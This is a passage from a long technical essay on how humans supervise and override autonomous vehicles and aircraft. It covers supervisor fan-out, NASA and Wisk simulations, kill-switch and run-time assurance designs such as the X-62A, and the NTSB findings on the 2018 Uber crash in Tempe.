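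All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene, but Waymo's other figures can be used to calculate an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, which amounts to some 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they would provide an average of less than two minutes of help per trip.

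### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Seventy agents for 3,000 cars is about 43 cars each. The agents answer requests from a shared queue and don't each watch 43 cars, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as "overseeing" the fleet. The ratio is therefore little help in estimating how many aircraft a remote supervisor could look after.

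Robotics researchers have a simple estimate for that number, which they call the fan-out:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time it needs when attended) + 1

If an aircraft can fly for nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute of it, one supervisor can handle ten such aircraft. During the nine minutes, the supervisor can give a minute each to the nine others.

The formula assumes that each aircraft needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one, and that each needs the same amount. It also assumes that the supervisor switches between aircraft instantly, although someone who has been concentrating on one aircraft needs time to work out what another is doing. It assumes that tired supervisors work as quickly as rested ones. Finally, it requires knowing how long an aircraft can safely be left unattended, which is hardest to predict when something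 is about to break.

The formula's most serious weakness is its assumption that aircraft need attention one at a time. If each aircraft needs attention 10% of the time, as in the example, but at random times and independently of the others, a supervisor of three aircraft would face two or more demands at once 2.8% of the time. With ten aircraft, the number the formula allows, this rises to 26%, even though the average work per aircraft is the same.

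Even 26% is too low if there is only one supervisor, because it is calculated as if each aircraft gets help as soon as it needs it. With one supervisor, the second aircraft must wait, and a third may need help before the supervisor has reached the second. In a standard queueing model, where the gaps between requests and the time to deal with them both vary at random, two or more aircraft need attention at once about 6% of the time in a group of three and about 65% of the time in a group of ten.

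In practice, aircraft also tend to need help at the same time. A thunderstorm over an airport affects every aircraft due to land there, and a failed radio mast may cut off several at once. A single supervisor could go an hour without an urgent problem and then have five.

Waymo's shared queue handles random variation in demand well. If 50 cars out of 3,000 needed an agent on average, the number would usually stay within about 15 of that, and 70 agents would nearly always be enough. The queue does not help when many cars have the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that replies were delayed and some cars held up traffic.

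Sharing a queue is also easier with robotaxis than with aircraft. An agent can suggest a way round a blocked lane from a picture, without knowing the journey so far. Someone who takes on an aircraft with a fault may need to know its fuel or battery state, its clearance from air traffic control and what the last person tried, and passing on that information takes time.

### Simulations with three, five and ten aircraft

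The NASA simulation that Rorie and colleagues describe tested what happens as the number of aircraft per pilot grows. Each pilot flew one, three and five simulated Reapers, large military drones, in separate 40-minute trials. The pilots had to keep clear of other traffic, fly circuits over assigned places, watch a camera feed and talk to air traffic control. NASA deliberately kept them busy and gave them no automation designed for handling several aircraft.

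The display let a pilot work on only one aircraft at a time, so it mattered whether a conflict involved the aircraft that the pilot had selected. The main results were these:

| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a single conflict, aircraft selected | 12.3 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Response to a single conflict, aircraft not selected | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
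| Response when two aircraft had conflicts at once, aircraft not selected | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Circuits completed, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Time spent circling beyond the assigned time | 16 s | 76 s | 211 s |
| Workload score | 32 | 66 | 76 |

Pilots were responsible for only three cases in which aircraft came too close together, all of them slight. With five aircraft, pilots got more done in total but left each one circling for more than three minutes too long. They seem to have put keeping the aircraft apart, the most important task, ahead of the others. A military drone can keep circling, but an electric air taxi with passengers and a limited battery may not be able to.

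Two simultaneous conflicts, which averages don't show, roughly doubled the response time for the aircraft that the pilot had not selected. NASA started the double conflicts with the 55-second alert, so a response after 30 seconds was still in time. With the 25-second alert, the same response would have been too late, although pilots might have hurried more.

NASA also left one pilot out of the analysis because that person responded far more slowly and was far worse at keeping aircraft apart than everyone else. This is reasonable for measuring how a typical pilot performs, and 15 others remained. A regulator deciding how many aircraft a company may assign to one person would also need to know how the worst pilot performed.

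One participant called five aircraft "definitely the workload max" and recommended two-hour stints because the work was exhausting. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks, but answering occasional queries from a lorry should be much lighter work.

More recent work at Langley suggests that the job becomes a different one somewhere above four aircraft. Politowicz and Chancey's project, MPATH, is a control station for studying how people supervise small drones, which stand in for air taxis. In its early studies, in 2021 and 2022, six people handled simulated drones and seven handled real ones, all one at a time. The researchers presented another paper in January 2026 at the SciTech Forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The institute's magazine, Aerospace America, quotes the paper's conclusion that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally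 change the task" and would probably need a new display.

This finding is weaker than some reports of it suggest. The team flew five real drones at once, but again with one person for each. It then ran simulations in which people monitored several drones, and showed them still pictures of how a display with ten might look. The participants thought ten would spread their attention too thinly. None of them supervised ten, so the finding rests on their informed opinion of a picture rather than on a measured failure. The comparison also went straight from four to ten, so it doesn't support the conclusion, drawn by a consultant who attended the presentation, that the limit is four. Politowicz, a co-author, told the magazine that the limit depends on what the person has to do.

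Participants also said they could deal with only one problem at a time and would have to leave routine flying to the automation. This is consistent with the slow responses to double conflicts in the earlier simulation. These findings suggest that a company should estimate how many problems its supervisors can expect at once before deciding how many aircraft they can watch.

In July 2026 the air taxi developer Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, announced that it had tested having one person supervise three aircraft. Remote supervision matters more to Wisk than to most companies because its aircraft has no cockpit. Wisk (2026) reports that supervisors in its California laboratory were connected to a NASA airport simulator, where air traffic controllers handled the flights with their existing tools and procedures. The aircraft followed set instrument routes between two airports in the San Francisco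 Bay Area. Brinkmann, writing for Aerospace America, adds that the tests lasted four days and included missed approaches, diversions and more than one emergency at a time.

The simultaneous emergencies are the most valuable part of this design, because with three aircraft they would otherwise be so rare that four days of simulation might not produce any. But Wisk published no results that show how well the supervisors coped. According to its release, the teams measured response times, situational awareness and workload. For workload they used NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate the demands of a task, and the Bedford scale, on which they rate their spare capacity. The release doesn't give the workload scores or the number of supervisors, and Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated at a time or per day.

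Those scores would matter because the workload score in NASA's 2018 simulation doubled between one aircraft and three. Wisk's automation is presumably far better suited to the job, and its supervisors may have found three aircraft easy. Or they may have managed safely but had no capacity to handle another problem. The release calls the test proof that one person can manage several flights safely, but its published evidence shows only that somebody completed the scenarios.

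### Who can do the job

If the aircraft does most of the flying, the person on the ground may not need to be a pilot. Martos and Duerksen tested this with six people and a simulated electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Three were licensed pilots with between 315 and 7,600 hours of flying. They used controls modelled on the F-35B's, with an autopilot and displays like those in a modern light aircraft. The other three, who had never flown an aircraft, a drone or a flight simulator, used a more automated system called EZ-Fly.

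On the final approach, the non-pilots stayed closer to the planned path than the pilots did. The automation flew that approach for the non-pilots, while the pilots had to disconnect the autopilot and land by hand. The study's summary reports that the non-pilots "flew safer and more precisely", but the result shows that the software was more precise than three pilots new to this kind of aircraft. It provides almost no evidence about the non-pilots' flying skill, because they needed hardly any.

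The pilots and non-pilots differed most in an emergency, when the battery's cooling system failed. All three pilots turned back but failed to reach the landing site, while all three non-pilots got there because the automation diverted the aircraft. The pilots had about 30 seconds to make the right decision and took longer, partly because their display showed a yellow message until the temperature was critical and turned red only when it was too late to get back. Two of the pilots had flown airliners, where amber means that a problem does not need immediate action. A clearer warning might have saved some of their flights, so the experiment doesn't prove that pilots with this level of automation would generally fail.

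When part of the battery failed instead, with a red message from the start, everyone returned safely.

The researchers also placed a jet on the runway during the approach. All three non-pilots and two of the three pilots noticed it in time, but the third pilot saw it only when flying over it. This was one of the few moments when the non-pilots could contribute, because spotting a jet on a runway doesn't require pilot training.

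The study cannot separate the effect of training from that of automation, because the non-pilots used a more automated system than the pilots did. With three people in each group, it was also too small to show a modest difference. Martos and Duerksen nevertheless conclude, plausibly, that people need less training as reliable automation takes over more tasks. They expect that someone with only basic ground instruction could eventually operate a passenger aircraft, from the cockpit or remotely. For now, they recommend basing remote pilot training on the existing private pilot and instrument training, with some subjects added and others removed. The FAA has not adopted these recommendations as policy.

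One subject they would change is calculating on paper whether an aircraft's load is safely balanced. All three pilots had long since switched to apps, and all three failed it. The non-pilots didn't have to do the calculation because their display showed that the load was out of balance, and they told the experimenter how to move it.

Companies currently ask for very different qualifications. Joby wanted a commercial pilot with an instrument rating for the J208, while Aurora requires a driving licence, a clean record and its own training course. The difference makes sense if Joby's remote pilot has to talk to air traffic controllers and command the flight, while Aurora's specialist only advises a lorry that can pull over. A supervisor of three air taxis would have less to do for each aircraft than Joby's pilot, but could still face an emergency in one while another was approaching to land.

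The FAA study gives little guidance on such a person, because each participant had only one aircraft. The non-pilots also faced only failures that the software could already handle, not faults that it misidentified or failed to detect, where a pilot's knowledge might have changed the outcome.

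## How the override is built

A safety pilot's command overrides a computer's only if engineers have built the aircraft that way. Often they give the pilot control of a part near the end of the chain that carries commands to the rudder or throttle, so the pilot can block any command from earlier in the chain. They can also fit a motor too weak to hold a control against a person's hand, or write software that chooses between the commands or mixes them.

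### Switches and a clutch: NASA's SR22

The override on NASA Langley's SR22 relied on position and force. The aircraft's research computer turned headings from the ground station into steering signals for the autopilot. Howell and colleagues describe a switch on the centre console that the safety pilot could set to "Normal" or "Research". On "Research", the autopilot followed the computer's signals. On "Normal", it followed the aircraft's ordinary satellite navigator, and the ground station's headings had no effect.

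The switch changed only the steering. Commands to climb or descend reached the autopilot on separate wires, so the safety pilot needed other ways to stop them. The pilot could disconnect the autopilot with a button on the control stick, overpower it by hand, pull a circuit breaker within easy reach, or cut power to all the research equipment with a single switch.

The safety pilot could stop the autopilot more easily than correct it. To let the computer set the climb rate, NASA had disconnected the knob pilots normally use to set it. The autopilot's buttons still worked, so the pilot could press one to hold the current altitude, but could not select a gentler climb without taking over.

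The throttle had its own motor, which pushed the lever through a rod. The motor ran only while the safety pilot had its clutch switched on and the systems operator, who sat in the back, had it enabled in the software, so either of them could stop it. NASA set the clutch to slip at 41.3 inch-pounds, which is about seven pounds of push at the end of a six-inch lever. That was enough to move the throttle through its whole range, but the safety pilot could overpower it by hand. At 4.9 degrees a second, the motor took about eight seconds to move the throttle from one end to the other, which gave the pilot some time to catch a wrong command.

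The systems operator ranked between the safety pilot and the ground station. A setting on the operator's screen allowed commands from the back seat and blocked those from the ground.

### All must agree to engage, any one can disengage

The autothrottle engages only if everyone agrees, but any one of them can disengage it. This rule suits any system less trusted than the pilot it replaces, because engaging the system by mistake may put it in control when nobody is ready to watch it, while disengaging it by mistake returns control to a pilot who can fly. The rule makes less sense if there is no such pilot, or if the pilot has no time to take control.

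Suppose a disconnect fails once in every 1,000 times that somebody needs it. If engineers add a second one that works independently, and either is enough, both will fail only once in every million times (1,000 × 1,000). But each can also disconnect by mistake. If each does so on one flight in 1,000, at least one of them will do so on about one flight in 500.

Automatic monitors can avoid some of this trade-off by voting. If two of three monitors must agree to disconnect the system, a failure to disconnect requires two to fail at once, which happens about three times in a million. A mistaken disconnection also requires two errors on the same flight, so it is about as rare. Voting would not suit a safety pilot, who must be able to disconnect the system without anyone's agreement.

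These figures hold only if the disconnects fail independently. If one in 20 of their failures came from a shared part, such as a battery or a connector, that part alone would disable both once in 20,000 demands, 50 times the calculated rate. Adding a third disconnect on the same battery would barely reduce this.

The SR22's disconnects shared little hardware. For example, a hand on the throttle lever needed no electricity, and the research power switch didn't depend on the button on the stick. But nearly all of the disconnects depended on the safety pilot. If the pilot misses one dangerous fault in 100, adding switches cannot bring the failure rate below one in 100. Only another person or an automatic monitor can. The systems operator could also disable the software's control, which provided some of that protection.

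NASA also prohibited engaging the modified autopilot below 500 feet, where a late or mistaken disconnection would have left the pilot little height to recover.

### The Airspeeder crash

An uncrewed aircraft has no one on board to take the controls, so the remote pilot has to send the override by radio. If the override is needed because the radio has failed, it may not reach the aircraft.

In July 2019 an Australian company, Alauda, demonstrated a drone called the Airspeeder Mk II to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The 95 kg drone had four propellers and was a three-quarter-size version of a crewed racing aircraft that Alauda planned to build. A remote pilot flew it with a hand-held transmitter. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), reports that the pilot lost control about 65 seconds after take-off. A colleague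 beside him tried to operate the "kill switch", which should have stopped the motors, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, but nobody was hurt.

The colleague worked the kill switch by typing a command into a laptop with a bare transmitter hanging from it on a cable. On board, the kill switch and the flight controller were connected at a single relay, an electrically operated switch that carried the flight controller's power. This made the kill switch less independent of the flight controls than its separate battery and radio frequency suggested. The two also sat in the same box, which Alauda had taken from a second drone after a hard landing the day before. Nobody had inspected the box's circuit boards since.

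The relay stayed closed unless the kill switch opened it. Alauda chose this arrangement so that a fault in the kill switch would not bring down a drone that was flying normally. The drone would therefore keep flying even if the kill switch had failed, and because the radio link to the switch ran only one way, the crew could not find out about the failure until they needed the switch. The switch had worked in a check before take-off, but Alauda had not tested its signal across the display area.

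If the main link failed, the flight controller levelled the drone and kept the motors at their last setting. The drone had just begun a climbing turn when the link failed, so it kept climbing.

The AAIB could not establish why either system failed. The drone had no flight recorder, and the impact had damaged the boards. A relay and a battery lead had come off the kill switch, but the switch worked every time once investigators reattached them. Alauda's own investigators attributed the loss of the main link to a frequency conflict. Damage inside the shared box could explain both failures. Two separate faults are also plausible, because the workmanship on the boards did not meet even the lowest class of the industry standard.

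The AAIB said it would have been safer for the kill switch to trigger automatically as soon as the link was lost. Alauda's procedure was for the crew to move people away and try to reconnect first, but they had little time. If the drone was flying at the permitted speed of 11 metres a second and a height of 20 metres, they would have had 2.1 seconds to trigger the switch for it to fall within the 45-metre safety buffer, and 4.8 seconds before it could reach the guests' viewing platform. But the drone flew at up to 25 metres a second. At that speed it could have travelled 50 metres after the motors stopped, so even an instant reaction might not have kept it inside the buffer.

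The AAIB would also have preferred a relay that opened if the kill switch lost power. Such a relay would have made a mistaken disconnection more likely, and every disconnection meant a crash. The AAIB accepted that risk because the drone was supposed to stay over ground the organisers had cleared of people. The same design would be a poor choice for an air taxi over a city, because the aircraft needs something on board that can fly it to a safe place, as a lost-link plan is meant to do.

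### Automatic backups and the X-62A

An aircraft can also carry a program that monitors the autonomous function and replaces its commands with a backup's near a limit. Engineers call this run-time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely way to certify advanced control systems in the near term, because engineers cannot yet prove enough about how neural networks will behave. If the monitor and the backup are simple enough to verify, the autonomous function can be complicated and even unreliable, although the protection covers only the limits that were specified.

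The best-known example is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses as a variable-stability aircraft. The experimental software runs alongside the original flight control computer, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*. Either the safety pilot or the aircraft can disconnect that software. The Air Current reports that the automatic disconnect uses a set of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Force left the trips unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft to carry artificial intelligence (AI).

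AI programs from several developers first flew the X-62A in late 2022, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong (DARPA, 2023). In 2023 they flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which is too little time to leave everything to a safety pilot.

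The safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it is unclear how much flying it covers. Kohler gives a total of 21 test flights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* counts 21 before the dogfights began. Kohler also doesn't say how often the safety trips disconnected the AI. If they did so often, the safety pilots' record would be better evidence that the trips worked than that the AI flew safely.

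The Air Force has since used the aircraft for other tasks. In one campaign, an AI program guided by an infrared sensor made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

A backup can be faulty, so it needs testing before anybody relies on it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight in which a neural network brings one aircraft into formation with another. The plan for this flight is to test the backup with a scripted controller as well as the neural network. The scripted controller can be programmed to fly toward a limit that a neural network might never approach if it works well. The plan also keeps the aircraft far enough apart for a safety pilot in either one to recover if the backup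 fails.

### Sharing the controls near a limit

A backup that takes over completely at a limit interrupts whatever the aircraft was doing. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler kind on the X-62A. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

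The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. The software predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started that turn now, and finds h, the smallest margin from any limit along that path. It then sets λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant the designers choose. λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, which leaves the pilot in control, and rises to 1 when no margin is left, which gives the backup control.

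Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees a second towards a forbidden area, while the backup commands 10 degrees a second away from it. When λ is 0.25, the aircraft rolls towards the area at 12.5 degrees a second (0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 10). When λ reaches 0.75, it rolls away at 2.5 degrees a second, although the pilot hasn't moved the stick.

The team ran 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot supplied the commands in place of an AI program and tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden area. The aircraft exceeded the limits on g-force (the load a pilot feels in a hard turn or pull-up) by fractions of a g, because its real response was more complicated than the software's model.

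When the pilot kept pushing down at the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The team could have reduced this by giving the backup more control, but chose to leave more with the pilot. Along the edge of the forbidden area, λ was close to 1, so the pilot's roll commands had almost no effect. The pilot could still disengage Guardrails, and ended one test that way.

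The system's mathematical proof of safety applies only to a simplified aircraft flying without wind. Guardrails did not control speed, and the aircraft slowed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. Without these limits, a system could keep the aircraft above the floor but let it become too slow to fly properly.

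### When the pilot and the machine disagree

If a pilot and an automated backup give opposing commands, the design has to favour one of them. The usual argument for favouring the pilot is that the pilot may have information the backup lacks. For example, a false altitude reading could make the backup pull up hard to avoid ground that the pilot can see is far below. The FAA's policy on optionally piloted aircraft requires that the pilot in command be able to override any automation immediately.

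The argument for letting the machine take control is strongest close to the ground. Singletary and colleagues note that flying into the ground has been the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents. Hard manoeuvres can leave a pilot unconscious, and so unable to override anything, or disoriented enough to push the stick the wrong way. The Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, therefore rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash.

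Auto GCAS avoids most conflicts with the pilot by acting late. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* explains that the system acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it doesn't interfere with a mission unnecessarily. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by then probably needs help. At least for dangers that a computer can predict reliably, this is better than always giving priority to either the pilot or the computer. But a late pull-up leaves less height to spare if the prediction is wrong.

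A remote pilot has a weaker claim to final authority than a pilot on board, because the situation may change before a command arrives. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, consider round-trip delays of 0.2 to 10 seconds while another aircraft approaches. Their software works out in advance how long the uncrewed aircraft can safely wait in each situation. If the pilot's command arrives within that time, the aircraft makes the kind of manoeuvre the pilot wanted, adjusted for what has happened since. If it doesn't, the onboard system avoids the traffic alone.

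There were no near mid-air collisions in 10,000 simulated encounters, and the aircraft used pilots' commands 15.81% more than with the onboard system alone. This suggests waiting for the pilot doesn't have to make a collision more likely. But no human pilots took part, so the simulations can't show whether a real pilot would choose sensible manoeuvres or be confused when the aircraft altered them.

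### When the autopilot gives up

Many autopilots disconnect when they can no longer control the aircraft, leaving the pilot to take over at the worst moment. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) propose involving the pilot earlier, using a measure they call capacity for manoeuvre, the fraction of a control's movement that remains unused. If an elevator can move 20 degrees and the autopilot holds it at 15, a quarter is left. An autopilot can mask damage for a long time by using up this reserve, so the aircraft seems to fly normally.

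A simulator study tested two ways of using the measure. In one, the pilot watches the reserve and takes over when it falls too low. In the other, the autopilot keeps flying, and the pilot gives it a rough estimate of how effective the damaged controls still are and tells it how much performance it may give up to preserve some reserve. Both designs followed the intended path more closely and kept more in reserve. The participants were one airline pilot with 2,600 flight hours and several university students, all trained for the task by the experimenter. The results justify trying the idea with more pilots, but they don't show that it works in an ordinary cockpit.

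Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, ask when a person should try to take over if the attempt may fail. Their model uses a version of the rule for engaging and disengaging, in which the machine gains control only if both sides agree. The person can try to take it back alone, but succeeds only with probability p. If h measures the effort and distraction of an attempt, trying is worthwhile when the expected benefit of human control is at least h ÷ p. An override that works half the time therefore needs twice the benefit of one that always works. When the benefit is larger still, the machine should offer control to the person, which makes the transfer certain.

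The rule is most useful for small problems, such as a car that keeps its lane badly. If the alternative is a crash, the benefit is so large that almost any chance of success justifies trying.

In a lane-keeping calculation with no human participants, Banik and Hovakimyan found that their switching rule reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout. Leaving the person in control throughout reduced it by 17.64%, so most of the gain came from assuming that the person steers better. The switching rule improved on constant human control by only about 1%.

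### What a backup does to the person watching

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues asked 28 volunteers who were not pilots to identify ships from a simulated patrol aircraft that an automated pilot flew. Some of the ships were armed and damaged the aircraft if it came too close. In one version, the volunteers had to change the aircraft's route to avoid these ships. In the other, a backup steered around them automatically.

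The backup greatly reduced the damage when there were many ships, which is when the volunteers had the least attention to spare. But they also seemed to know less about their surroundings with it. With many ships, 70.3% answered a question about the situation correctly without the backup, and only 44.4% with it. The drop may be partly because the questions differed. Without the backup, volunteers had to recall how many ships of one colour had appeared, while with it they had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area, which may be harder. With few ships, the backup made no difference to their answers.

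Sometimes there were too many armed ships for the backup's calculation to find a solution. The aircraft then kept flying towards them, with no warning that the protection had stopped working. Volunteers could still change the route by hand, and if they didn't, their aircraft was damaged. Eye trackers showed that they looked at the control station just as much with the backup as without it, so they had not simply stopped watching. A warning would at least have told them when to take over.

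## Whether a safety pilot can step in in time

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act, and many faults come without one. The safety pilot must then notice the fault, decide to take over and move the controls, and the aircraft must respond, before an accident becomes unavoidable.

### The time budget

These steps have to fit into a time budget:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the aircraft to respond ≤ time the danger allows

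Suppose, using invented figures, that an aircraft on its approach is 30 metres up and sinking at 3 metres a second. Its software has misjudged where the runway begins, so the aircraft will hit the ground short of the runway in 10 seconds. Once the safety pilot pulls up and adds power, the sink rate falls by 1 metre a second every second. The aircraft takes three seconds to stop sinking and loses 4.5 metres in that time. This leaves 25.5 metres, or 8.5 seconds, for the pilot to notice the error, decide what to do and act.

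| | Hand on the switch | Hand in the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 2 s | 2 s |
| Time to decide | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Time to act | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Height lost before the pilot has control | 12 m | 16.5 m |
| Height lost while the aircraft responds | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Lowest point | 13.5 m | 9 m |

Both pilots take control before their aircraft hit the ground, and having a hand on the switch makes a difference of only 4.5 metres. If each pilot is looking at a tablet and takes four seconds longer to notice, the pilot with a hand on the switch has control after 8 seconds, with half a second to spare. The other pilot needs 9.5 seconds, so that aircraft hits the ground.

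A more violent fault can leave both pilots too little time. If the software pushes the nose down and the sink rate jumps to 6 metres a second, the aircraft needs 18 metres to stop sinking instead of 4.5, because that height grows with the square of the sink rate. That leaves 12 metres, or two seconds, for a pilot to step in, and even the readier pilot needs four. At 300 metres, the same fault would leave 47 seconds. This is why the FAA's policy on optionally piloted aircraft keeps remote control above a minimum height until tests have gone well.

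### Watching a system that rarely fails

People are bad at monitoring automation, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the system and handle what it can't. Most of the time, that person has nothing to do but watch. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

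A pilot who seldom flies by hand also loses skill, becoming slower and less accurate, yet the automation is most likely to disengage in conditions that demand better flying than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which least often need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

People also learn from experience that looking away does no harm, as when a pilot watches 1,000 correct landings and never has to step in. Consistent with this, research reviewed in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that people are worse at catching the failures of a system that seldom fails. Researchers call the resulting lack of attention automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, in aviation accidents and in the grounding of a passenger ship.

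Recent work on ships mostly repeats the warning. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) treats it as widely accepted that people's minds drift when they supervise highly automated systems. *Human factor influences* offers some evidence the other way. In its experiment, 32 people supervised simulated vessels from a shore control station for either 5 or 30 minutes before something went wrong. The longer wait affected their boredom but made only a minor difference to their performance. This is reassuring about short watches, but Bainbridge expected attention to fail at about 30 minutes, and the experiment tested no longer waits. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, where something was likely to happen.

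### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and the streetlights were on. The system had been driving for 19 minutes without a break, and the only person in the car was a safety driver, whom prosecutors later charged.

The NTSB combined the car's data with video from a camera facing the driver:

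| Time before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Software places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
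| 1.2 s | Software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second wait before any braking | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still waiting | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 s | Hands over steering | Turns the wheel |
| 0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 s later |

The software had more than five seconds of data about the pedestrian but could not use most of it, because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Without those positions, it could not predict that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing this way.

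Uber had also restricted the system's emergency braking. Engineers worried that a false alarm would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency, without alerting the driver. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, full braking from the moment the software detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20, assuming the brakes needed 0.3 seconds to take effect.

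The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

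With these protections off, preventing a crash depended on the driver. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been paying attention to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

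The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 243 feet from the point of impact, and the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. That limit seems slightly strict, since the car needed about 73 feet to stop at the braking force the police measured. Braking 2.6 seconds after the bend would have been enough if the brakes reached full force immediately.

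But a safety driver, unlike an ordinary driver, also has to decide whether the car will deal with the pedestrian by itself. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only if a collision was imminent. An attentive driver who followed that rule might have spent a second or two waiting for the car to slow down. The NTSB's estimate therefore applies better to a driver who brakes for any pedestrian than to one who first waits to see whether the car will brake.

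Uber used to put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded events on a laptop from the passenger seat. In the autumn of 2017 the company gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet had made the recording simpler and Uber could run more cars with one person in each. The NTSB found that this gave the driver more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet, and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch for one.

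Uber had a camera pointed at every driver but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. It still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The driver in the crash was not among them, and she had received a reward for her performance at the end of 2017. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

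The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's distraction. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

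The board's view that the driver's distraction was a typical effect of complacency is only partly convincing. She had put her phone in position about 15 minutes before the drive, so her attention did not simply fade as the car performed well. Having completed the route 73 times may explain why she thought it safe to watch television, but the crash provides little evidence about how long safety drivers can concentrate when they try.

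### Where test pilots kept their hands

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about safety pilots who were doing their job. It describes tests that Ribbit, a Canadian company that develops autonomous aircraft for remote areas, ran between 2021 and 2023 with a Quad City Challenger 2, a two-seat light aeroplane. The aircraft was in motion for about 200 hours, including automatic taxiing, take-offs and landings. The study covers two test pilots and three engineers.

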